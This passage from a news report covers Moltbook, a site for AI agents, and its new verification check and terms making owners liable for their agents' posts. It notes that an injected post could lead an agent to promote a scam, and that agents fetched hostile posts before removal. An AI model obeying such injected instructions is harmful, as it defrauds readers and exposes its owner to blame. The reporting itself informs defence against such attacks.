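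It is unclear how many agents have passed the new check. On June 6, the site listed about 7% of its registered agents as human-verified. If that label refers to the March check, most registered agents had not passed it.

The new terms also make owners "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do. Under Moltbook's five earlier rules, agents were responsible for the content they posted and owners were expected to monitor them, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Digital Today reports that the terms also set a minimum age of 13 and disclaim the reliability of AI-generated content. The terms give owners more reason to restrict their agents, but they don't block hostile text. If an injected post leads someone's agent to promote a scam, the owner could be held responsible for what the agent posts, despite being a victim of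 the injection.

The post that Tsai reproduced also mentions broader rules on restricted content, without giving their wording. Meta does not appear to have disclosed whether these rules cover instructions aimed at other agents, whether Moltbook scans posts for such instructions, or how many posts and accounts it has removed. It also does not seem to have explained how it ranks suspicious posts, reported any results from the new verification, or said how many agents fetched hostile posts before it removed them.
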